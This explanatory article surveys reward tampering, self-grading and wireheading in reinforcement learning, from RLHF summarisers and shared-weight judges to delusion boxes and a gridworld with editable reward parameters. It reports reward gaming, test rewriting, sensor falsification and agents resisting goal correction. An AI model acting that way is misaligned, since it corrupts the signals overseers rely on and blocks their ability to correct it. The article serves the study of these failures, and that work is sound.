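# Reward tampering and self-grading: reward functions outside and inside the policy

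## What it means for a reward function to be outside or inside the policy

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. The scoring procedure may be part of the system or change during training, although the usual account assumes it is separate and fixed. For example, an agent that writes software may have permission to edit the script that grades its work, and a language model may grade its own output. Reward tampering occurs when a system improperly changes the process that produces its reward. In self-grading, the grade a model states for its own output serves as its reward.

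### A model that writes summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a language model that the AI company OpenAI built to condense a Reddit post into fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model is the policy, which is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what a system observes into what it does. It observes a post and assigns a probability to every possible summary, and the system draws one according to those probabilities.

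To score the summaries, the team paid people to compare about 64,000 pairs of them. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. The reward model gives any summary a single number. In the last step, policy optimisation, a learning algorithm changes the policy's weights (the network's numerical parameters) to raise the policy's expected reward. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

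"Reward" can mean three things here, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. The intended reward is the score that would correctly reflect what the designer wants, which here is how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. No program computes this score, and people disagree about it too. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a sample of comparisons. The implemented reward function is the program, model or person that computes the score, here mainly the reward model. The observed reward is the number that reaches the learning algorithm. Normally this is the reward model's output for the real summary of the real post, but a fault or an intrusion along the way could change it.

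The implemented reward differed measurably from the intended one. When people edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter in the process, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time. The larger reward model, which was biased towards length, scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time.

### The two claims in "fixed outside the policy"

Someone who says that a reward function is fixed outside the policy is making two claims. One is that the policy's actions cannot alter the scoring. The summariser produces text, the text goes to a separate program, and nothing the summariser writes can edit that program. Where this claim fails, the policy has reach by action: it can alter the scoring process, or falsify the inputs to it, through what it does. (The summary is itself an input, of course, and the policy may write whatever summary it likes. Reach by action means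 something beyond that, such as swapping the post that the reward model sees.)

The other claim is that training the policy does not alter the evaluator. It fails when there is reach by training, meaning that updates to the policy also change the evaluator, either because the two share weights or because the score comes from the policy's own outputs. Stiennon and colleagues started both their policy and their reward model from models trained on the same human-written summaries. This shared starting point does not create reach by training, because once the two are separate copies, updating one does not change the other.

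Either claim can fail without the other, which gives four arrangements.

| | Actions cannot alter the scoring | Actions can alter the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Training leaves the evaluator unchanged** | Tests on a separate server | A scoring script in the agent's workspace |
| **Training also changes the evaluator** | A judge that shares the policy's weights | A self-assigned grade used as reward |

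When the tests are on a separate server, a coding model submits a program and gets back a pass or a fail. It cannot open the test files, and weight updates do not change them. If the tests are instead in the model's working folder, a model with editing rights can rewrite them, though weight updates still do not. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put test rewriting in the last of their four levels of exploitation, where a policy alters the medium through which oversight operates.

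A judge that shares the policy's weights has the opposite weakness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes self-rewarding language models, which use one network both to write responses and to judge them. When writing, the network may have no access to the judging prompt or the recorded scores, but every update to the writer also updates the judge. A self-assigned grade has both weaknesses, since the model writes a summary and then writes the number used as its reward. Africa and Ting test this set-up in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025).

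Calling a reward function "fixed" also requires specifying a time span. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting new comparisons and retraining their models on all the comparisons collected so far, and some of the new comparisons involved summaries by the current policy. Their reward function therefore changed over the project, partly in response to what the policy wrote. It stayed fixed during each run of policy optimisation, and the new information between runs came from people.

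### What the gradient looks like

A little calculus makes reach by training precise. Write θ for the policy's weights, y for a summary, π(y) for the probability that the policy writes y, and R(y) for its reward. Policy optimisation tries to raise the expected reward,

J = E[R(y)] = Σ π(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible summaries. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Suppose that R does not depend on θ. Then only π changes when the weights change, and since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

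∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

In practice the algorithm draws some summaries, scores them, and makes each one more or less probable according to its score. It uses the reward only as a number. As *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out, the method needs no derivative of the scoring function, so a test suite or a person can do the scoring.

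Now let the evaluator depend on the same weights θ. Both factors in the sum change, and the product rule gives a second term:

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)].

The first term changes which summaries the policy writes, while the second changes their scores without changing the summaries. If a network scores its own summaries and nothing else constrains those scores, following the second term just raises the scores.

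The extra term can be useful. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the standard gradient assumes ∇R = 0, and they deliberately restore the missing term. They train a language model to be a judge, with a reward that depends mainly on how close its predicted score is to a known correct score. The second term pulls the prediction towards the correct score. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a similar construction. Its reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to a reference answer after some reasoning, and its second term amounts to ordinary supervised learning on that answer. In both cases, a correct score or reference answer from outside the model determines what counts as an improvement, whereas a model that only grades itself has no such external standard.

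The extra term also vanishes in one common case where the reward depends on θ. The full reward that Stiennon and colleagues used subtracts a penalty, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the policy from drifting too far from π₀. The penalty contains π(y), so the reward depends on the policy. But the penalty contributes −β E[∇log π(y)] to the extra term, and that average is zero, a standard property listed in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) that follows from probabilities summing to one, so the one-term formula is still correct for the summariser.

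When a model grades its own work, it writes both a summary y and a grade g, and the reward is g. The reward of a given pair (y, g) does not depend on θ, so the one-term formula applies. But the action now includes the grade, so the update contains the term g ∇log π(g | y), which makes high grades more probable for the same summary. Averaged over the grades the model might give, this term equals the gradient of the expected grade, which is the same extra term that appears when the reward depends on θ.

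### Why blocking the term does not stop the drift

Programmers can easily block the second term by having the software treat the score as a constant when it computes the gradient, so that updates are not computed to make the judge more generous. But each update still changes θ, and the judge of the next batch runs on the new θ. If a step moves the weights by a small amount Δθ, the score of an unchanged summary moves by roughly ∇R(y) · Δθ. Blocking removes this change from the objective but does not make it zero, and the change may be harmful. For example, training that makes the policy write longer summaries could, through the shared weights, also make the judge score long summaries higher, and the next update would then reward length more strongly. This loop would not be visible in any single gradient because it runs across updates.

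Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, provide some evidence about what happens when the gradient runs through a reward computed from the policy. Their reward is "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's predictions of each next token are from treating every token as equally likely. When they optimised this score directly as a loss, so that the gradient ran through it, performance collapsed. When they blocked that gradient by using the score as a plain number in a policy-gradient method, training was stable. A three-billion-parameter model went from 54.4% to 61.2% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 63.6% it reached with correct answers as the reward.

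Self-certainty rose even in the models that Zhao and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers. This suggests that an evaluator inside the policy, such as self-certainty, can shift when nobody is optimising it. Some of the rise may come from the trained models writing different solutions, though, since each model's certainty was measured on its own responses.

The obvious remedy is a frozen judge, an evaluating model whose weights do not change while the policy trains. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one to avoid giving the policy a moving target. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a compromise in which the policy trains against a frozen snapshot of the evaluator for one round, and the evaluator is then updated with newer data before the next.

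Much then depends on where the refreshed evaluator gets its labels. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compares critics that decide whether a new driving policy should replace the old one. After one generation, a critic refreshed on labels it produced itself differed from a sealed outside judge by 0.095, about twice the 0.045 for a critic refreshed on true labels. In every run, the self-labelled critic kept a policy that did worse than its predecessor in a city absent from training, while the sealed judge rejected all 15 candidates.

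### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

Reward gaming means scoring well through a flaw in a reward function that stays unchanged. For example, a summariser might pad its sentences because the reward model gives longer summaries higher scores. Reward function tampering means improperly changing the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it, for instance by overwriting the reward model's weights or altering the labellers' recorded choices. Reward-input tampering means falsifying the information that the reward function receives. A summariser could do this by replacing the post that the reward model reads with a one-line post that its summary fits perfectly. Both tampering categories come from a causal analysis by Everitt and colleagues. Their hypothetical example of reward-input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, registers as having arrived,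 and stops driving.

The distinction matters because gaming and tampering need different fixes. Leike, Krueger and colleagues observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a better reward model would in principle fix gaming, while tampering may require stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. Even a perfectly accurate reward model does not help if the policy can overwrite it.

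The boundary between gaming and tampering is blurry in places. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a kind of gaming, since the reward function stays intact and only its input is misleading. One robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Africa and Ting list this as exploiting a loophole in the reward function, but it looks a lot like falsifying the evaluator's view. A designer who corrects the reward function also changes it, so a change counts as tampering only if it is improper, meaning that it breaks conditions the designer was relying on, and the code alone doesn't always show whether it does.

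Wireheading means raising the reward signal by controlling its source or measurement instead of doing the task. The word comes from a 1969 novella by the science fiction writer Larry Niven, but the idea goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it compulsively, and Everitt and colleagues note that the rats even forgot to eat and sleep. The current produced the signal that food would normally produce, without the food. The rats did not install the electrodes, and a language model that receives its own grade as its reward is in much the same position, because its designers made the grade its reward.

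### A fixed outside function can still be gamed

Keeping the reward function out of the policy's reach prevents tampering, but it doesn't fix flaws that were there from the start, and a policy under enough optimisation pressure tends to find them. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by optimising summarisers to different degrees against one fixed, early reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell while predicted preference did not, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's judgements. Leike and colleagues report the same pattern in an Atari game, where a new agent trained against a frozen reward model had a rising predicted score while its real game score fell sharply.

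Zhao and colleagues found a case where the outside evaluator did worse than the inside one. They compared self-certainty computed by a frozen copy of the original model with self-certainty computed by the policy itself as it changed. Around the hundredth update, the policy scored by the frozen copy began appending an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score. Answers suddenly got longer and accuracy collapsed. The policy with the changing evaluator never did this. The result shows that freezing the evaluator is not always the cautious choice, but it comes from one experiment on a small model and doesn't show that changing evaluators are safe in general.

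A frozen evaluator can also become less accurate without anyone attacking it. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compares the verdicts of three fixed evaluators of mathematical proofs with those of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. All three evaluators lost accuracy as the policy changed, at very different rates. An engineer watching only the training reward may not notice the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with weak automatic graders kept earning more reward until the end of training or very near it, although their quality, as judged by a panel of stronger models, had already peaked and begun to fall.

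## Idealised agents that can rewrite their goals or deceive their senses

Between 2003 and 2016, several researchers worked out what a perfectly rational agent would do if it could rewrite its own code or choose what its sensors report. Their agents are mathematical definitions, and some could never run on a real computer. Such an agent assigns a value to each future that an action might lead to, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The value comes from a utility function, which takes a history of the agent's actions and observations and returns a number. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which that number is the latest reward. Whether trained networks choose actions in anything like this way is an empirical question.

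### A machine that must prove its rewrites useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. It starts with two components. The first interacts with the world and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The second searches for mathematical proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the utility function, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial software. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for some candidate, that

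utility of rewriting now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on.

If the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not automatically accept the first small improvement.

Both sides of the inequality use the machine's current utility function. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not switch to a bogus utility function that yields enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove the switch useful by its current one. The protection extends to later rewrites, because a proof that one rewrite is useful must account for every further rewrite it makes possible.

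The proof requirement means that the machine will miss some real improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A machine that finds no proofs keeps its initial code.

For reward tampering, the more important gap is that the proof requirement protects the formula that adds up the rewards but not the rewards themselves. In Schmidhuber's typical case, the utility is the expected sum of future rewards, and each reward is an input from outside the machine. If the machine can prove that some action will hold its reward input at the maximum, that action is useful according to the present utility function. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best behaviour is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" as fast as possible, and where the machine may delete most of its software, including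 the proof searcher, to do so. He calls these environments uninteresting, but for a designer who wanted the machine to do something else, they are examples of wireheading.

### The argument that agents protect their goals

Even an agent without a proof searcher can have a reason to keep its goal. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, that almost any sufficiently capable agent will try to preserve its utility function. A change to the agent's software affects everything it does afterwards, and the agent judges that future by its current goal. A later version with a different goal would usually achieve less of the current one, so the agent judges the change to be bad. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them.

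Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is itself a physical thing stored somewhere:

- A utility function can refer to itself. If it rewards the agent for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, the agent does best by changing it.
- Storage may be expensive, in which case the agent might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use.
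- An agent in a conflict might add a term that values retaliation, even costly retaliation, and show its opponents the new code to deter them.

In a similar case, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that criminal systems might accept terms in their utility functions that favour obeying the law, in order to avoid incarceration. Both cases fit the main argument, because the agent accepts a modified goal only when it expects that doing so will serve its original goal better.

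The talk also discusses wireheading, using the example of a chess-playing robot that stores its number of wins in a register. If the utility function is the number in the register, the robot can raise that number without playing chess. Omohundro proposes defining the utility function by what the designer wants to happen in the world. This is good advice, but it doesn't solve the main difficulty, which is that the robot gets information about the world only from its sensors and its own records.

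### Three ways to value a changed goal

The goal-preservation argument depends on the agent judging the future by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether the agent does so depends on how the designer defines expected utility. The definition has to specify which utility function scores the future and which policy chooses the agent's later actions. The paper also showed that a designer who forgets about self-modification can easily get this definition wrong.

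Suppose an agent values paperclips at one point each. It can keep its goal and make 10 paperclips, or it can instantly rewrite its goal as a function that always returns 100, after which it makes none.

| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the future goal ("hedonistic") | 10 | 100 | Rewrite |
| By the current goal, ignoring the change ("ignorant") | 10 | 10 | Either |
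| By the current goal, with the change foreseen ("realistic") | 10 | 0 | Keep |

The ignorant agent scores both options at 10 because it predicts that it will go on making paperclips after the rewrite. The realistic agent predicts that its successor will have no reason to make any.

In symbols, let h be the history after action a, let V(h) be the value of everything that follows, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount the future. The hedonistic agent maximises

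Q(a) = E[u_new(h) + γ V(h)],

where u_new is the utility function that the action installs. The other two maximise

Q(a) = E[u_now(h) + γ V(h)],

and differ only inside V. The ignorant agent computes V as though its present policy will choose all later actions, while the realistic agent uses whatever policy the action installs.

Everitt and colleagues proved one theorem about each agent. They limit utility to at most 1 per step, so no history can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A hedonistic agent reaches this maximum by changing its utility function to the constant 1. They illustrate this with a chess agent that sends its moves through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function. Once it does so, it no longer has any reason to play chess. It might then be indifferent to being switched off, or it might care only about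 surviving to keep collecting utility. The paper does not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

According to the second theorem, an ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself. It therefore has no motive to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and could wreck its own code by accident.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later changes into also acts optimally by the original utility function, along the course of events that actually unfolds. The proof is by induction. If a successor policy would act worse than the current one after some observation, judged by the original function, then installing it has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the current policy, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent therefore will not install it, and the same reasoning applies to whatever policy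 it does install. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves in the same way.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which may still damage themselves. Knowing that every optimal policy is harmless is more useful for safety.

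The theorem relies on strong assumptions, mainly that the agent knows what each self-modification will do and plans perfectly. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey of proposed defences, concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity, although many believe such machines would choose not to do it. The two positions are compatible because the theorem describes agents with the realistic definition but does not explain how to build one.

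A realistic agent is also hard to correct. If the designers realise they should have asked for staples, the agent predicts that the new goal will produce 0 paperclips instead of 10, and it resists the change. If they planned to let the utility function improve as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later developed the realistic valuation into a formal design for reinforcement learning called current-reward-function optimisation.

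Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out the chess agent altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. In the paperclip case, suppose that the utility function reads a counter on the factory wall. An agent that sets the counter to 100 and makes nothing scores 100 by its current goal, against 10 for honest work. Protecting the goal does not prevent this, because the agent has no need to rewrite it.

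### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analysed this kind of deception using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on the observation that the world returns and passes the result to the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything.

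Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ mainly in their utility functions. The agents resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run them, but they are a useful test because their failures don't come from a lack of intelligence.

The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the box to report a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. The first quantity is larger when

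P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent whose average reward is 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If its average reward is 0.9, it may need to be about 91% sure. A higher average reward can therefore delay the switch to the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as necessary.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations satisfy some test, and prefers to get it soon. It also uses the box, programming it to display the shortest series of observations that passes the test whenever passing without the box would take longer. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. Because the real world is complicated and leads to prediction errors, this agent has the box produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

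Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the delusion box. Its utility rises as its observations rule out possible environments, so it gains most from observations it could not have predicted. Many possible environments contain a delusion box, and the agent cannot learn which of them it is in from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it has to observe the real environment.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as statements with supporting arguments and do not claim full proofs for all of them. They add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. This fits the gap in Schmidhuber's design, where the code stays intact while false information flows into it. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent seems unhelpful to most designers, because one interested only in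 surprising observations does little for someone who wants, for example, paperclips.

Of the three agents that use the delusion box, the reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can still observe everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker must replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. This difference matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau work through a simplified case in which the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that makes the box report zero. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then receives full reward exactly as long as its code remains intact. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive, and its undistorted view of the world helps it survive. The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma,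 because watching for threats exposes it to unpredictable observations.

### Learning what to value from experience

The philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 to replace the reward with a utility function that the agent learns. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains the design, the agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and a set of rules for updating it from the agent's history of actions and observations. To evaluate an action a, it considers every possible future history h and every candidate utility function U:

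value of a = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over utility functions. The essay's example is a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone's workplace or home. If the drone sees the customer leave for the office, it gives more weight to the utility functions that favour a delivery there.

This design can deal with the delusion box because a history includes actions as well as observations. A utility function can give a high value to a history in which the drone flies to the office and sees the customer take the sandwich, and a low value to one in which it programs a box to show the same scene. Everitt and colleagues mention this as the main advantage of general utility functions over rewards. The designer still has to write utility functions and updating rules that make the right distinctions, and the proposal does not supply them.

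The formula also scores each history by the utility functions the agent would believe in after it, a little like the hedonistic valuation. Suppose the updating rules treat a text message as proof of where the customer wants the sandwich, and the drone can send that message itself. If home is closer, the drone can forge a message naming home, and the easier delivery then counts as the right one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which such manipulation is a problem for some types of agents, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

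Careful updating rules would also help. If the rules treat the customer's wishes as a fixed fact, and take correct account of the drone's own influence on the evidence, then the laws of probability require that

Σ P(h | a) P(U | h) = P(U)

for every action a. The average belief after an action equals the belief before it. A forged message carries no information about the customer, so the drone cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction. But this works only if the rules are right about what counts as evidence.

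### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different approach, in which the agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard illustrates this with pet dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, and cares about this even though no current observation shows it. Watching a film about unhappy dogs would change Hibbard's observations but not Hibbard's beliefs about the pets.

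In the formal version, the agent spends a training period experimenting, and adopts as its model the program q that best explains its history h, with a preference for short programs. It then switches to a utility function defined on the hidden states z of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

The designer cannot know in advance what model the agent will learn, so the original code contains a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent must later match to something in that model.

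Hibbard tests the idea in a world of three on-off variables. The agent can observe two of them, s and v, and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, r. The variables follow a regular cycle, except that s has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at each step. The agent can also throw a switch that replaces its readings of s and v with values of its own choice, which amounts to a delusion box.

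An agent that keeps watching always knows r, because r is the value s had one step earlier. If it threw the switch, it could still extrapolate from the last real readings, but each step would carry a 1% chance of a disturbance it couldn't see. After about 70 steps, the chance that at least one had happened would be about 50%. Its guesses about r would get worse and its expected utility would fall, so it leaves the switch alone, even though the box could show it any readings it liked. The agent values readings only as evidence about r.

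Hibbard acknowledges that the example does not prove anything about a broad class of agents. The example also depends on the 1% disturbance. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict r forever without observing it, and would lose nothing by deluding itself. The method also fails if the designer knows nothing about the environment, because the designer then can't write the description that the agent has to match.

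### When the model is wrong

One objection to model-based utility functions is that they inherit the mistakes of the agent's model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. An agent needs an accurate model to do anything competently, so on this view the need for one is not a special problem for model-based utility.

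This answers only part of the objection. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will make false predictions, and it can learn from them if it survives its experiments or watches someone else's. But an agent can predict its observations perfectly and still attach its utility to the wrong thing. Suppose that during training the factory camera shows a paperclip exactly when one is there. The designer's description of a paperclip, perhaps a set of pictures, could match either the metal object or the image on the camera, and the training data are consistent with both. If the agent matches the description to the image, its utility function rewards photographs of paperclips as much as paperclips, and no failed prediction will reveal the error.

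Reducing Suffering's *How Likely Is Wireheading* describes the network that makes sugar taste good to an animal as already a very simple model of the world, one that a convincing artificial sweetener fools. A richer model can include the existence of sweeteners and the fact that labels are usually accurate, which lets the animal tell the two apart. The essay describes a continuum from simple rewards to rewards based on beliefs, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat formally. Along this continuum, a better model detects more imitations but is never guaranteed to detect them all.

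The agent's planning makes the remaining errors more serious, because it searches for the actions that the model scores highest, and these include the actions whose value the model overestimates most. If the paperclip agent's model counts a photograph of 100 paperclips as 100 real paperclips, it gives holding the photograph up to the camera a score of 100 and making 10 paperclips a score of 10. The true score for holding up the photograph is 0, since it adds no paperclips to the factory. This happens even though the agent has kept its original goal and its sensors are working normally.

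## A gridworld with an editable reward function

In practice, a reward function is usually a program stored in the agent's environment, and the people who run the system want to be able to correct it. A realistic agent, in the sense of the 2016 theorem, would protect that program from damage but resist correction just as firmly. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, look for designs that avoid tampering and still accept correction, and test each one in a world small enough to work through by hand.

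### Rocks, diamonds and two reward parameters

The world is a grid of squares. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. There are one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the user wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks left out of it. Two more squares hold the reward parameters, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, which set the reward for each object in the goal area. The observed reward at time t is

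R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in goal area).

Each parameter is either −1 or +1, and it flips when the agent stands on its square. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The initial values are reversed, so the implemented reward function starts out rewarding rocks. The user stands directly below the agent's starting square, and when the agent steps onto the user's square, the user sets both parameters to the intended values.

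The designers rely on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the parameter squares. Doing either counts as reward function tampering.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes another version of this world, in which the agent changes the reward by pushing a "reward-word". According to the post, hacking into the computer that holds a reward function has the same structure. A Super Mario game provides a partly real example. Some versions have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score.

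A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the sum of its observed rewards, each calculated with the parameters in force at the time. Its best plan is to make both parameters +1 and push everything into the goal area. If all three objects fit, it then observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Passing the user doesn't prevent this, because the agent can flip the rock parameter back afterwards.

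### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out which designs remove the reason to tamper. In these diagrams, square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the utilities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and circles are all other variables. A solid arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

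Write A₁ for the agent's first action, S₂ for the resulting state of the grid, Θ₂ for the parameters after the action, and R₂ for the next reward. The diagram for the standard agent contains two kinds of path from action to reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the first path, by moving objects. The second path, which runs through the reward function, is the warning sign of reward tampering.

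Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved the rule behind this reading in *Agent Incentives*. They imagine giving a variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else about the agent's decision stays the same. If this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that controlling X is a means to utility. They proved that a diagram with a single decision permits such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility.

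If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X doesn't affect that utility. In both cases the thought experiment leaves the utility unchanged, so there is no incentive. To complete the proof, the researchers show that whenever a path does lead from the decision through X to a utility, some choice of numbers for the diagram produces an incentive.

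A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one, because an arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another, and the actual numbers may remove the dependence. For example, if the initial reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path through Θ₂ would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by flipping a parameter. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, we have to calculate the rewards to see that the agent gains from tampering, which gives it an observed reward of 3, more than it can observe in any other way. A diagram also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and its conclusions depend on how well the designer knows what causes what.

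*Agent Incentives* applies the theorem to a recommender system. The posts the system shows affect a user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect clicks, so a system that maximises clicks may have an incentive to change opinions. The paper suggests instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. No path then leads from the changed opinions to the reward, so the system would not gain by changing them, though it might still do so as a side effect.

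A second rule is that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn something from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a fitness tracker to illustrate the difference between this incentive and a direct one. A system may gain from better tracker firmware because it provides better information, but it may gain directly from changing the person's physical activity.

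Designers can also remove paths by making the agent short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) applies the same theorem to agents trained on their immediate reward plus an approval score for the action. These agents have a control incentive only on the present state and its rewards, while an ordinary agent also has one on later states and rewards. In the gridworld, this training would remove the reason to flip a parameter now and collect rocks later. It would not help once the rocks were in the goal area, because flipping the parameter would then change the next reward.

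### Scoring the future with the current reward function

The design that Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation goes back to the Gödel machine. At time k, the agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the function in force at time k. The change to the objective is a single subscript:

standard agent: maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

current-function agent: maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

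where both sums run over the times t after k. The agent cannot influence Θ_k, because Θ_k is already settled when it acts.

The agent's objective may change from one step to the next. An agent could push rocks into the goal area for a while, receive a correction, and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. Economists and computer scientists call such behaviour time-inconsistent, and the agent can treat it in one of two ways when planning.

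One type of agent, which the paper calls TI-considering, predicts that its later actions will follow whatever function is then in force. This is the realistic agent from the 2016 paper. By the initial function, a rock is worth 1 and the diamond −1. If the agent avoids the user, it will go on to gather two rocks, for a score of 2. If it passes the user, it will later gather the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. If it sets both parameters to +1, it will gather everything and score 2 − 1 = 1. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and gathers rocks. In the diagram, the relevant path is

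A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

which runs through the agent's own next action A₂. Changing the function matters to this agent only because it changes what the agent will do.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it, given three assumptions:

- The function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
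- It carries no information about how the world works.
- It is state-based: it scores the state of the world and not the future values of the reward parameters.

Each of Omohundro's three exceptions to goal preservation breaks one of these conditions. The function isn't private in the cases of deterrence and costly storage, and it isn't state-based if it rewards its own alteration. The second assumption fails if, for instance, the agent has a reason to make an edit because the user's reaction would teach it something useful.

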